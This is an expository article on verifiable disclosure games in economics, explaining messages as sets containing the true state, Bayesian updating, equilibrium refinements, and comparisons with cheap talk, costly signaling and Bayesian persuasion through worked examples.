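# Verifiable disclosure: sender-receiver games in which every message is a set of states that contains the truth

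## The setting: an informed sender, an uninformed receiver and a statement that cannot be false

In game theory, a verifiable disclosure game models one person, the sender, trying to influence another, the receiver, with statements that may be vague but cannot be false. The sender knows a fact that matters to the receiver, who does not know it and has to make a decision that affects them both. In the standard case, a seller knows how good a product is and a customer is deciding whether to buy it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) adds a prosecutor who chooses which incriminating evidence to show a judge, a chief executive who decides which financial statements the board will see, and a job candidate who chooses which certificates to list.

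The sender in these cases usually wants the same thing whatever the facts are. A lawyer wants a ruling for the client, guilty or not, and a seller wants the sale. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) points out that bare assertions from such senders are not credible, since every seller would make whichever assertion brought in customers. Evidence, however, establishes a fact regardless of who presents it and why. A sender who cannot lie can only choose how much of the truth to tell. Economists who study these games ask how far this choice lets the sender mislead a receiver who thinks carefully.

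### The order of play

The fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not is called the state. The game then runs as follows.

1. Chance (game theorists say "nature") draws a state, and only the sender sees it.
2. The sender sends the receiver a message about the state. The message has to be true.
3. The receiver reads the message, revises their beliefs about the state and takes an action.
4. Both players collect their payoffs, which depend on the action and, at least for the receiver, on the state.

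Only the state is secret. Both players know the prior probability of each state, each other's payoffs and which messages the rules allow. The sender learns the state before speaking, so a sender with bad news can choose a different message from a sender with good news. The receiver acts last and takes whichever action looks best at that point, since neither player has made a binding promise about how to behave.

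Silence also counts as a message. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, treated it as the statement that quality is one of the possible qualities, which is true and contains no new information for the buyer.

Suppose a seller has one item, whose quality is a number between 0 and 1. Quality is uniformly distributed on that interval, so the chance that it lies below 0.3, for example, is 30%. The seller knows the item's quality. The buyer buys if and only if expected quality, given everything the buyer has heard, is at least 0.6. The seller earns 1 from a sale and 0 otherwise.

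We can read the 0.6 as a fixed price in units of quality, so a buyer who takes the item gains its quality minus 0.6. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe the same kind of problem for an employer who cannot change the wage and can only decide whether to hire. The seller's payoff does not depend on quality, so the owner of a worthless item wants the sale as much as the owner of an excellent one. Economists call this state-independent preferences.

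Average quality is 0.5, so a buyer who had to decide before hearing anything would not buy. The seller therefore has to say something that changes the buyer's decision. If the item's quality is 0.7, the seller may say "exactly 0.7", "at least 0.6" or "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9", but not "at least 0.8", because that would be false.

### Beliefs before and after a message

The receiver starts with a prior, a probability for each state. After the message arrives, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities into a posterior.

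Grossman's example is a seller of boxes of apples who knows how many apples each box contains. In a simplified version, a box holds 10 apples with probability 1/2, 20 with probability 1/4 and 30 with probability 1/4. Under this prior, a box holds 17.5 apples on average. The seller truthfully says, "There are at least 20 apples in this box."

Ten is out. It is tempting to stop there and reason that 20 and 30 were equally likely before, so they are equally likely now, and the box holds 25 apples on average. But this is right only if sellers with 20 apples and sellers with 30 apples use that sentence equally often. Suppose instead that a seller with 20 always says "at least 20", while a seller with 30 says it half the time and otherwise says "exactly 30". Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is the probability that the state occurs and the message follows, divided by the total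 probability of the message:

- 20 apples, and the seller says "at least 20": 1/4 × 1 = 1/4
- 30 apples, and the seller says "at least 20": 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8
- the message in total: 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8

The posterior probability is therefore (1/4) ÷ (3/8) = 2/3 for 20 apples and 1/3 for 30 apples, so the expected number falls to about 23.3.

The receiver learns from the literal content of the message, which rules out some states, and from knowing who would be inclined to send it. In an example from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a certain standard, and the buyer may well infer that it does not exceed the standard by much.

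### Equilibrium, and the messages that nobody sends

The sellers' habits in that calculation were arbitrary and would not last. If the buyer pays in proportion to the expected number of apples, a seller with 30 who says "at least 20" gets paid for 23.3 of them, and one who says "exactly 30" gets paid for all 30. A seller with a full box would therefore always say "exactly 30". An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior and belief in which no seller would gain by making a different statement.

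Most of this literature uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies what the sender says in each state and what the receiver does and believes after each message. Titova and Zhang's definition imposes four conditions. In every state, the sender's message must do at least as well as any other true message, given how the receiver responds. After every message, the receiver's action must be best given the posterior. The posterior must come from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It must also give no weight to any state that the message excludes.

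The phrase "wherever the rule applies" is needed because Bayes' rule cannot be applied to off-path messages, which nobody sends in the equilibrium under consideration. Suppose no seller of apples ever says "either 10 or 30". That message has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The analysis must still include the message, because a seller with 10 apples could send it, and whether that seller is content to say something else depends on what the buyer would have concluded from it.

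Grossman faced this difficulty. If there are three possible qualities and sellers of each quality choose one statement, sellers make at most three different statements in equilibrium. But a statement could name any of seven sets of qualities, and a seller can choose any set that contains the true quality. To show that a seller's choice is the most profitable, the theorist has to specify what buyers would pay after every other statement that seller could make.

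Perfect Bayesian equilibrium puts few limits on what the buyer believes after an unexpected, or off-path, message. If the seller unexpectedly says "either 10 or 30", the buyer may assign any probabilities to 10 and 30, but none to 20, because the message is still true. After a message that names a single state, such as "exactly 30", the buyer knows that there are 30 apples, even if no seller was expected to send it. Grossman's own definition was stricter about off-path messages. Under it, buyers work out which sellers would have found the statement their most profitable true option, and believe that the seller is one of those.

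The receiver must be required to respond sensibly even to messages that are never sent, because Milgrom showed that implausible equilibria survive otherwise. Nash equilibrium, an older and weaker concept, requires only that each player's plan be a best reply to the other's. In the market with the 0.6 threshold, the buyer could plan never to buy, whatever the seller says, and every seller could plan to stay silent. A seller would gain nothing by talking, since the buyer would refuse anyway, and the buyer would be right to refuse, since expected quality is 0.5 when every seller is silent. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a buyer who would turn away a seller with proof of quality 0.9, at a loss to both of them. Milgrom called such equilibria unnatural and instead used sequential equilibrium, a close relative of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that David Kreps and Robert Wilson had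 recently introduced. It requires the buyer to listen to any report, form a conjecture consistent with it, and act on that conjecture.

### What makes a statement verifiable

The rules of the model prevent the sender from making a false statement, but in actual markets and courtrooms something has to enforce truthfulness.

Grossman observed that if a seller says a box holds ten oranges, the buyer can count them for free. Weighing a diamond requires a scale, but the buyer does not have to weigh it before paying. The seller can guarantee in writing that the buyer may return the diamond if an objective party finds it lighter than stated. Grossman's argument requires that a third party can check the seller's statement afterwards at negligible cost.

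Other statements rest on documents, audits and tests. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) opens with a share offering at which the firm's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by their investment bankers, and a demonstration of new technology. The audited accounts come close to what the model assumes. The forecast is further from it because it concerns the future, and a reviewer can vouch for the method more easily than for the number. Even a good document can leave more than one possibility open. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, someone who shows a deed to a house with their own name on it proves that they have either owned a house or acquired a forgery.

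The threat of punishment can also keep a sender from lying. Milgrom's 1981 article mentioned truth-in-advertising laws alongside product demonstrations as reasons why a salesman might be unable to misreport. A seller can be sued for a false claim, and an adviser can be fired for one. Penalties make lies unprofitable rather than impossible, and only if detection is likely enough and the penalty large enough. The model leaves out detection and penalties and treats the deterred lies as impossible.

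Some claims fall outside the model because no one could check them. A doctor can specify a medical school, a class rank and the number of malpractice suits pending, but Grossman noted that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not detailed enough to verify. "At least 20 apples" is vague in a different way, because it leaves the number open but is still definitely true or false of any given box.

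The model excludes lies, although real sellers do make unsupported claims. Grossman defended this exclusion for the case where checking is free. A seller who is telling the truth loses nothing by guaranteeing the claim, so buyers will assume that a seller who offers no guarantee is lying and will treat the claim as if the seller had said nothing. This defense is weaker when guarantees are expensive, as they often are.

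The basic model also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as facts about the product. Milgrom acknowledged that verification here "takes an extreme form". A firm that has run a test can usually prove the result, but proving that it ran no other tests is much harder.

### Where the model comes from

The first papers were motivated by concern about markets in which sellers know more than buyers. In 1970, George Akerlof had described the "lemons" problem, in which buyers cannot tell good items from bad ones, so all of them sell at the same price and the owners of bad ones have good reason to keep quiet. This gave supporters of mandatory disclosure laws a natural argument. But such laws go further than a law against fraud, and it was not clear what they would add if sellers could already prove what they knew.

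*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) studies disclosure in tender offers, where a bidder for a company's shares has to state the purpose of the purchase. Grossman then generalized the result to product quality. He deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist who sells to each customer only once, so neither competition nor reputation gives the seller a reason to disclose. He showed that the monopolist still cannot mislead rational buyers, using an argument economists now call unraveling.

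Milgrom reached the same conclusion in a model of a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them but cannot alter them. The buyer chooses how much to purchase, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity. Milgrom called this a persuasion game, a name still in use, and suggested regulatory hearings and courtroom battles as further applications. The two authors each cited a 1980 working paper by the other, and Milgrom described the two proofs as essentially the same. Montero and Sheth (2019) list a precursor, a 1978 work by Viscusi, ahead of all three papers.

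In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need the competition, and that competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who lacks those advantages.

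In recent work, Titova and Zhang credit Milgrom and Roberts's article for the definition they use of a verifiable message, as a set of states that includes the true one. The idea is a little older. Grossman's seller already picks a set of qualities and declares that the true quality belongs to it, and the salesman in Milgrom's 1981 article reports a set that must contain the truth but can be as narrow as a single point or as wide as the full set of possibilities.

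## The message as a set of states

Grossman and Milgrom each described a statement as a set that has to contain the truth. Titova and Zhang formalize this idea. They write Θ (theta) for the set of all possible states and θ for the true one. A message m is a nonempty set of states, and M is the collection of allowed messages. In state θ, the sender may send any message in M that contains θ, but no other. By sending m, the sender claims that the true state is in m.

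The sender sends one message, and no message directly reduces the sender's payoff. Every message must contain the true state, which rules out false claims that are too low as well as those that are too high. For example, a seller with 30 apples cannot say "exactly 20".

There may be finitely many states, numbered 1 to N, or a continuum of them, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. If the state has several dimensions, such as a firm's sales and its debts, the continuum is a region without holes or dents that includes its boundary. Titova and Zhang call a continuum of this kind rich, and they assume that the prior gives each single state in it zero probability.

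### Counting the messages

Take the boxes that hold 10, 20 or 30 apples. Three states make seven nonempty sets, so there are seven messages:

| Message | Box holds 10 | Box holds 20 | Box holds 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 10 | available | – | – |
| exactly 20 | – | available | – |
| exactly 30 | – | – | available |
| 10 or 20 | available | available | – |
| 10 or 30 | available | – | available |
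| 20 or 30 | – | available | available |
| 10, 20 or 30 | available | available | available |

Each seller can choose among four messages, because the seller must include the true number and can include or omit each of the other two (2 × 2 = 4). With N states, the sender has 2^(N−1) messages available in each state, out of 2^N − 1 in total. With ten states that is 512 out of 1,023, so the truth requirement rules out slightly less than half of the messages.

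A message that names k states is available in exactly those k states. Forges and Koessler (2006), in *Long Persuasion Games*, call a message cheap talk if the sender can send it in every state. Here, only "10, 20 or 30" is cheap talk, and it has the same content as silence.

When quality can be any number between 0 and 1, there are too many messages to list. In set notation, "exactly 0.7" is {0.7}, the set containing only 0.7. "At least 0.6" is [0.6, 1], all numbers from 0.6 to 1, and the message that reveals nothing is [0, 1].

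Messages may also have gaps. For example, "either between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.9" is true of an item with quality 0.7 and of one with quality 0.15. Suppose that all qualities are equally likely and that the sellers in those two ranges, and only they, use this message. The upper range is three times as long as the lower one, so the buyer gives it a probability of 3/4. The midpoints of the ranges are 0.75 and 0.15, so expected quality is 3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The buyer who insists on at least 0.6 therefore buys, and the sellers of some very poor items make a sale without saying anything false.

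Sellers can have good reason to use such messages. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) study a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. If the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle, one message in the seller's best equilibrium covers both the qualities from 1/4 to 5/16 and those from 11/16 to 1. Their average quality is 3/4, the lowest average at which this buyer buys the bundle.

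### The restriction on the receiver's beliefs

The rule also constrains the receiver, who has to be certain after any message m that the true state lies in m.

Bayes' rule ensures that the receiver puts probability only on states in the message when senders actually use that message, but the theorist has to impose this condition separately for off-path messages. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists it as the condition that beliefs "respect evidence", and Forges and Koessler call it "consistency with certification".

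Without the requirement that beliefs stay inside the message, the market where the buyer insists on 0.6 has an equilibrium with no trade. Every seller says [0, 1], and the buyer reacts to any other message, even "exactly 0.9", by concluding that quality is 0. The buyer never buys, as in the equilibria that Milgrom called unnatural, but here refusing is the best response to every message, given what the buyer believes. All the other equilibrium conditions hold too. The requirement eliminates this equilibrium because a buyer who hears "exactly 0.9" can no longer conclude that quality is 0.

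### What a message proves and what the receiver infers

A message m proves that the true state is in m, whatever the receiver thinks of the sender. Anything more the receiver infers depends on how senders usually choose their messages.

Suppose that sellers with 30 apples always say "exactly 30". A buyer who hears "20 or 30" will then infer that the box holds 20. This inference depends on the sellers' habits. Whatever those habits are, the message proves only that the box does not hold 10.

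Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, make a similar distinction for evidence that falls short of proof. A defendant is accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. and has a surveillance video that shows him in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video does not prove his innocence, because he could have left at 9:25 and driven very fast, but it is perhaps more likely to exist if he is innocent. Bull and Watson call this the face-value signal. The jury can also learn from his decision to show the video, because that decision may depend on what he privately knows. If jurors think that guilty defendants are more eager than innocent ones to show such videos, seeing it may make them more inclined to believe he is guilty.

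In the model with sets, the face value of a message m depends only on which states it contains, because m is certain to be available in those states and unavailable in all others. If every sender who could send m did so, the receiver would rule out the states outside m and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Any further change in the odds comes from what the receiver infers about the sender's choice.

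Forges and Koessler show that, with finitely many states, every Nash equilibrium has an equivalent in which the receiver rules out only the states that the message excludes. The two equilibria lead to the same actions with the same probabilities in each state. For example, if the buyer infers from "20 or 30" that a seller has 20 apples, the seller could say "exactly 20" instead and get the same response. The receiver's odds between the states in the message can still differ from the prior odds, as they do when sellers with 30 apples say "20 or 30" only half the time.

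Their argument needs a richer language than Titova and Zhang's, with several messages for each set. Otherwise two messages that the receiver answers differently might shrink to the same set, and the receiver could no longer tell them apart.

### Borel sets, and why the definition mentions them

With finitely many states, any nonempty set of states can be a message. On a continuum, Titova and Zhang allow only Borel sets, which are the sets that can be built from intervals by repeatedly taking everything outside a set or merging a list of sets, even an infinite list. A message can be a single point, since {0.7} is what remains of [0, 1] after removing everything below and above 0.7. It can also have gaps, or consist of all the fractions between 0 and 1.

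The restriction is there because the receiver has to calculate the probabilities of messages. Under the uniform prior, the probability of a set is its length, but some subsets of the line cannot be given a length without contradiction, provided that lengths add up in the usual way and do not change when a set slides along the line. If a seller could send such a set, the buyer could not assign it a prior probability. The requirement that the buyer be certain that the state lies in m would also be meaningless, because being certain means that m has posterior probability 1.

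If messages must be Borel sets, each message has a prior probability, and a belief confined to it is well defined. This restriction doesn't limit sellers in practice, since any claim about quality that a seller would plausibly make describes a Borel set.

However, a message can have a prior probability of zero, even in ordinary cases. Under the uniform prior, every message that names a single quality, such as "exactly 0.7", has probability zero. If all sellers reveal their exact quality, Bayes' rule therefore requires dividing by zero for every message they send.

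Titova and Zhang therefore use a generalization called a regular conditional probability, which assigns a posterior to every message and requires these posteriors to average to the prior. The averaging requirement restricts the posteriors collectively, but not the posterior at an individual message of probability zero. For "exactly 0.7" this makes no difference, because the belief has to lie inside the message, which contains only one quality. But after "either 0.1 or 0.7" the buyer may assign any probabilities to the two qualities.

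Adding a single point to a larger message can also matter. The set [0.6, 1] and the same set with the quality 0.1 added both have prior probability 0.4. If every seller who can send the message does so, expected quality is 0.8 in both cases, because one extra point has no weight in the average.

Now suppose that the message is off-path. After [0.6, 1], any belief consistent with the message puts expected quality at 0.6 or more, so the buyer buys. After the enlarged message, the buyer can believe that quality is 0.1 and refuse. Titova and Zhang use such beliefs, which they call skeptical. The receiver attributes an unexpected message to a state that the message allows and that leads to the action the sender likes least. To persuade such a buyer, a seller with an item of quality 0.9 has to exclude every low quality, including those that had no chance of occurring.

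### Papers that allow only closed sets

Ali and colleagues, like Shishkin and colleagues, restrict messages to nonempty closed sets, all of which are Borel sets. A closed set contains its boundary points. "At least 0.6" is closed, but "more than 0.6" is not, because it leaves out its boundary point, 0.6. The sender can still state the exact value, reveal nothing, or name any union of finitely many intervals that include their endpoints, but can no longer say "anything except 0.5".

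One advantage is that a closed message always has a lowest quality, which a skeptical buyer can assume is the true one. The message "more than 0.6" has no lowest quality, and this can leave a game without an equilibrium. Another advantage is that closed sets have a convenient measure of distance, the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of either message to the nearest point of the other. The distance between [0.6, 1] and [0.61, 1] is 0.01. Adding the single quality 0.1 to [0.6, 1] moves the message by 0.5, although the message's prior probability does not change. With this distance the messages form a well-behaved space, so a theorist can define probabilities over messages as well as states.

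Closed messages cannot divide [0, 1] without overlapping. If low-quality sellers send [0, 0.2] and the others send [0.2, 1], a seller at exactly 0.2 can truthfully send either. Shishkin and colleagues allow such overlaps if they have probability zero, and have the seller on the border send the message that leads to the better action.

### The same rule in terms of documents

Real senders show deeds, certificates and test results more often than they announce sets. Theorists can therefore model disclosure by listing the documents that the sender could produce in each state. A document then proves that the true state is one in which the sender could produce it. The term "document" also covers actions, as in an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues about whether someone can play the piano. A pianist can perform a classical sonata or bang on the keys at random, while someone who cannot play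 can only bang. A sonata therefore proves that the performer can play, but banging proves nothing because anyone can do it.

To translate documents into sets, replace each document with the set of states in which it is available. The sonata becomes {can play} and the banging becomes {can play, cannot play}. Ben-Porath and colleagues give two conditions under which the translation also works in reverse, so that a description in terms of sets corresponds to some collection of documents:

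- Evidence is true. A set that the sender can prove in some state contains that state.
- Any state that the evidence does not rule out could have produced it. If a sender can prove a set in one state, a sender in any other state in the set can prove it too.

The need for truth is plain. To see why the other condition matters, suppose that a seller with 20 apples could get a certificate labeled "20 or 30" but a seller with 30 could not. Showing the certificate would then prove that the box held exactly 20, so the label would be wrong.

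Titova and Zhang's rule meets both conditions because a message is available in exactly the states it contains. But it also assumes that there is a document for every set, which fails in the piano example because nobody can prove an inability to play. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, describe the same asymmetry with an archaeological expedition. An explorer who has found a rare coin can show it or hide it, but one who has found nothing can't prove it, because no search could cover every hiding place. Economists use the term "evidence structure" for the rule that determines which messages are available in each state, and gaps like these affect how much the receiver can learn.

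### When one message is enough

The model gives the sender only one message, but under Titova and Zhang's rule this does not limit what the sender can prove. If two sets both contain the truth, so does their overlap, and the sender can send that instead. For example, a seller who wants to prove both "at least 20" and "at most 20" can say "exactly 20".

This may fail with documents. Bull and Watson call an evidence structure normal if, in each state, the sender has one message that proves as much as all of the available messages together. Formally, every state θ must have an available message m* such that, in any other state where m* is available, every other message available in θ is available too. Bull and Watson call m* maximal evidence. Lipman and Seppi had introduced essentially the same condition in 1995 under the name "full reports". Under Titova and Zhang's rule, the maximal evidence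 is the exact statement {θ}. In the piano example, the pianist's maximal evidence is the sonata, and everyone else's is the banging.

A sender who can show any combination of documents always has maximal evidence, because the sender can show all of them. The ability to combine documents is sufficient for normality but not necessary, since a single document may prove as much as all of them together.

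Ben-Porath and colleagues violate normality by adding a second kind of music and a time limit. A performer may be able to play nothing, only classical music, only blues, or both, and there is time for only one piece. A piece of either kind proves that the performer plays that kind of music, but leaves open whether they also play the other. A performer who plays both would need one piece of each kind to prove it. Normality holds again if there is time for two pieces.

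When evidence is normal, a theorist can replace documents with claims about the state. The sender can claim to be in a given state if and only if they have all the evidence that a sender in that state would have. For example, a pianist can pass for someone who cannot play, but not the other way round.

Bull and Watson give an example of how this fails without normality. The sender holds document Q in state X, document R in state Z, and both in state Y, but can present only one. The sender wants a reward in all three states. A judge who wants to grant it in X and Y but not in Z has to require Q in state Y, because a sender in Z could also present R. A judge who wants to grant it in Y and Z but not in X has to require R instead, so neither document can serve as proof of Y in both cases.

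## How verifiable messages differ from cheap talk, costly signals and prior commitment

A receiver can learn from a sender only if something stops the sender from sending the most flattering message in every state. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can't send a message that excludes the true state. Economists have studied three other restraints. In cheap talk, the sender can send any message in any state, and the choice of message doesn't directly affect payoffs, so messages can differ across states only if the sender's preferences do, or if several messages serve the sender equally well. In costly signaling, the sender can also send any message, but sending it reduces the sender's payoff by an amount that depends on the state. In information design, also called Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for generating messages before learning the state.

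In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009, published in 2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow write all four models as one game with different costs of sending a message m in state s. An infinite cost means the sender cannot send m in state s.

| Model | What restrains the sender | Cost of message m in state s |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable disclosure | False messages are unavailable | 0 if m contains s, infinite otherwise |
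| Cheap talk | Only the sender's own preferences | The same for every m and s |
| Costly signaling | Messages cost more in some states than in others | For example, m/s |
| Information design | A rule chosen before the state is known | 0 for the result that the rule generates, infinite for any other |

In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, the cost of schooling is m/s, where m is the amount of schooling and s is the worker's ability. Schooling costs a more able worker less, so a diploma can tell an employer something about ability even if the courses taught nothing useful.

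### Cheap talk, and why it earns the seller nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of cheap talk. The sender and receiver want similar but not identical actions. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state.

Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action 0.05 higher. Exact reports are not credible, because if the receiver believed them, a sender in state 0.5 would say 0.55. But the sender can credibly say whether the state is below or above 0.4. The receiver responds with 0.2 or 0.7, the midpoints of the two intervals. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.45, halfway between these actions, so senders in lower states prefer 0.2 and senders in higher states prefer 0.7. There is also an equilibrium with three intervals,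 but none with more. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct one.

In cheap talk, the literal meaning of words doesn't affect the equilibrium. It would be the same if everyone swapped "above 0.4" and "below 0.4". Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, note that there are strictly speaking no liars in cheap-talk models, because lying requires a common understanding of what words mean. A verifiable message has a meaning of its own, which is that the true state is in the set.

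Crawford and Sobel's sender wants a low action in low states and a high action in high ones, which is why the two intervals attract different senders. The seller of the running example wants a sale in every state. We can show that cheap talk earns this seller nothing:

1. Let p be the highest probability of a sale that any message produces. Every message is free and available to every seller, so all sellers choose messages that produce p.
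2. If p is above zero, the buyer must be willing to buy after every message that sellers send. Expected quality is then at least 0.6 after each of them.
3. Under Bayes' rule, these expectations average out to the prior expectation, which is only 0.5. So p must be zero.

The argument also covers a buyer who randomizes when indifferent. The result changes if the seller can prove quality, because any seller with quality of at least 0.6 can then name it exactly and make the sale. The seller therefore earns at least 0.4 in every equilibrium, and more in some, as a later section explains. The buyer can also gain. If only those sellers make a sale, the items sold have an average quality of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the buyer needs. Averaged over all items, the buyer's gain is 0.08, compared with zero under cheap talk.

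### Paying to be believed, or choosing a rule in advance

Now suppose the seller cannot prove quality but can stage a demonstration of any size m. The demonstration is useless to the buyer and costs the seller m divided by the item's quality. The buyer has decided to buy if and only if m is at least 0.6. A seller with quality 0.75 can pay 0.8 for a sale worth 1, so this seller stages the demonstration. A seller with quality 0.5 would have to pay 1.2, so this seller does not. Exactly the sellers with quality of at least 0.6 stage the demonstration, and the buyer is right to buy from them.

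The same items sell as when only those sellers prove their quality, but the seller spends most of the revenue on demonstrations. Averaged over all states, the seller takes in 0.4 and spends about 0.31, which leaves 0.09. The demonstration makes no claim that could be true or false, and it separates good items from bad ones only because its cost depends on quality. Ben-Porath and colleagues group Spence's model with Crawford and Sobel's because both rely on differences in what senders want or have to pay.

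In information design, the sender commits to a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. The receiver knows the rule and sees the signal. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts are, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 30%, so the judge always acquits with no information and convicts 30% of defendants with full information.

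The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This 60% conviction rate is the prosecutor's commitment payoff, the most that any rule can achieve.

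This works only because the prosecutor cannot alter the report afterwards. Otherwise, the prosecutor would report "guilty" for all 70 innocent defendants, and the judge would ignore the reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this commitment requires the sender to disclose everything the investigation finds but lets the sender choose not to find out everything. A law requiring prosecutors to report every forensic test would secure the disclosure, and prosecutors could still choose which tests to run.

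A sender in a verifiable disclosure game has made neither commitment, although in some settings verifiable messages earn as much as commitment would.

### When talk alone persuades a receiver

Ben-Porath and colleagues hold that bare assertions from such senders are not credible. This is right for a seller with one item whose quality is a single number, but too strong as a general rule.

Suppose a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. The think tank knows which one is good, but it only wants a reform to pass and earns 1 from either. Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo. If the think tank names the good reform, the lawmaker can believe it, because naming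 the other one would earn the think tank no more. The good reform then passes every time, even though the think tank proves nothing.

This example relies on the think tank's indifference between the two reforms. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyzes a version in which reform 2 earns the think tank 2 and reform 1 earns it 1. Honest advice then fails, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Some communication survives if the think tank makes its recommendation of reform 2 less reliable, by giving it always when reform 2 is good and one-third of the time when reform 1 is good.

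After this recommendation, reform 2 is good with probability 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. The lawmaker is then indifferent and passes reform 2 half the time. This gives the think tank an average payoff of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes.

With cheap talk, the think tank's payoff cannot exceed 1. Every message it sends must give it the same payoff, and at least one must leave reform 2 no more likely to be good than it was at the start. After that message, the best outcome the think tank can get is reform 1.

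If the think tank could prove which reform is good, it would earn 2 half the time and 1 the other half, or 3/2 on average. With commitment, it could use the same noisy recommendations, and the lawmaker could pass reform 2 every time the think tank recommended it. The think tank would then earn 2 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, or 5/3 on average. This would not work without commitment, because the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time.

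Lipnowski and Ravid turn this into a general result about senders with state-independent preferences, using a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. A sender with commitment can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph by mixing messages that lead to the two beliefs. A sender without commitment can use only level lines, because every message sent must give the same payoff. The highest payoffs form the graph's concave envelope under commitment and its quasiconcave envelope under cheap talk. With finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, cheap talk gives the sender either the best feasible payoff or strictly less than commitment does.

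Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), had already shown that such senders can communicate when the state has two or more dimensions and they care about the receiver's estimate of each. For example, the possible qualities of two products can be drawn as a square with a line through it, and the seller says which side of the line the truth is on. If one answer is better for the seller, gradually turning the line through 180 degrees swaps the two sides and makes the other answer better. At some angle in between, the two answers must be equally good, so the seller has no reason to mislead. This argument doesn't work for a seller with only one quality to report, because there is no line to turn.

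In one example, a buyer will purchase at most one of two products, each with quality uniform between 0 and 1. The value of buying nothing is also uniform between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows it. Without communication, each product has expected quality 1/2, so the buyer purchases one with probability 1/2. If the seller says which is better, that product's expected quality is 2/3, and so is the probability of a sale. The seller's statement raises the buyer's estimate of one product and lowers the estimate of the other.

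Credible talk can also cost the sender money. Chakraborty and Harbaugh study an auction where bidders care differently about two attributes of an object, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. In their uniform example, expected revenue is 1/2 if the seller says nothing. If the seller reveals which attribute is stronger, it is 4/9 with two bidders, 1/2 with three and 8/15 with four. The information raises some bids and lowers others, and with two bidders the lower bid sets the price. A seller using cheap talk can avoid this loss, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which messages carry no information and bidders ignore them.

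### How the ability to prove the truth can hurt the sender

Verifiable messages can remove this option. Suppose again that quality is uniform between 0 and 1, but let the receiver's action a equal expected quality, as when buyers bid the price of an item up to its expected value. The sender's payoff is √a, so a given price increase raises it more when the price is low.

Every sender wants the highest possible a, so under cheap talk all the messages they send must lead to the same action, 0.5. The sender's payoff is then √0.5, or about 0.707. If messages are verifiable, every sender reveals the exact quality, as the next section shows. The sender's average payoff is then the average of √q over q from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The ability to prove quality therefore lowers the sender's average payoff by about 0.04.

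A sender with quality 0.81 gains from disclosure, earning 0.9 instead of 0.707, while one with quality 0.09 earns only 0.3. The losses outweigh the gains, but senders who know their items are good have no reason to consider that. Before learning the quality of their items, all senders would have preferred a market in which nobody could prove anything.

If the payoff is a² instead, the order reverses. Full disclosure earns 1/3 on average and cheap talk earns 0.5² = 1/4. If the payoff is simply a, both earn 1/2. The difference comes from the payoff's curvature, since a sender with payoff √a dislikes spreading out the receiver's estimates and one with payoff a² likes it. This fits Kamenica and Gentzkow's results, in which a sender who can commit reveals nothing if the payoff is concave in the receiver's beliefs and everything if it is convex. In all three cases, the receiver learns more from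 verifiable messages than from cheap talk.

Titova and Zhang note that either verifiable messages or cheap talk can be better for the sender in their model too, where the receiver has finitely many actions. For some preferences, every equilibrium with verifiable messages gives the sender a higher expected payoff than every cheap-talk equilibrium, and for others the reverse is true.

The sender can also lose in another way when it chooses how much to learn about the state. In an example from *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), the sender makes this choice in secret. With cheap talk alone, the sender earns 2. Adding one message that proves particularly good news lowers this to 5/3. The sender would do better to learn nothing, but cannot commit to that once good news can be proved and is therefore worth looking for.

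### Talk that the receiver can check, and proof that costs money

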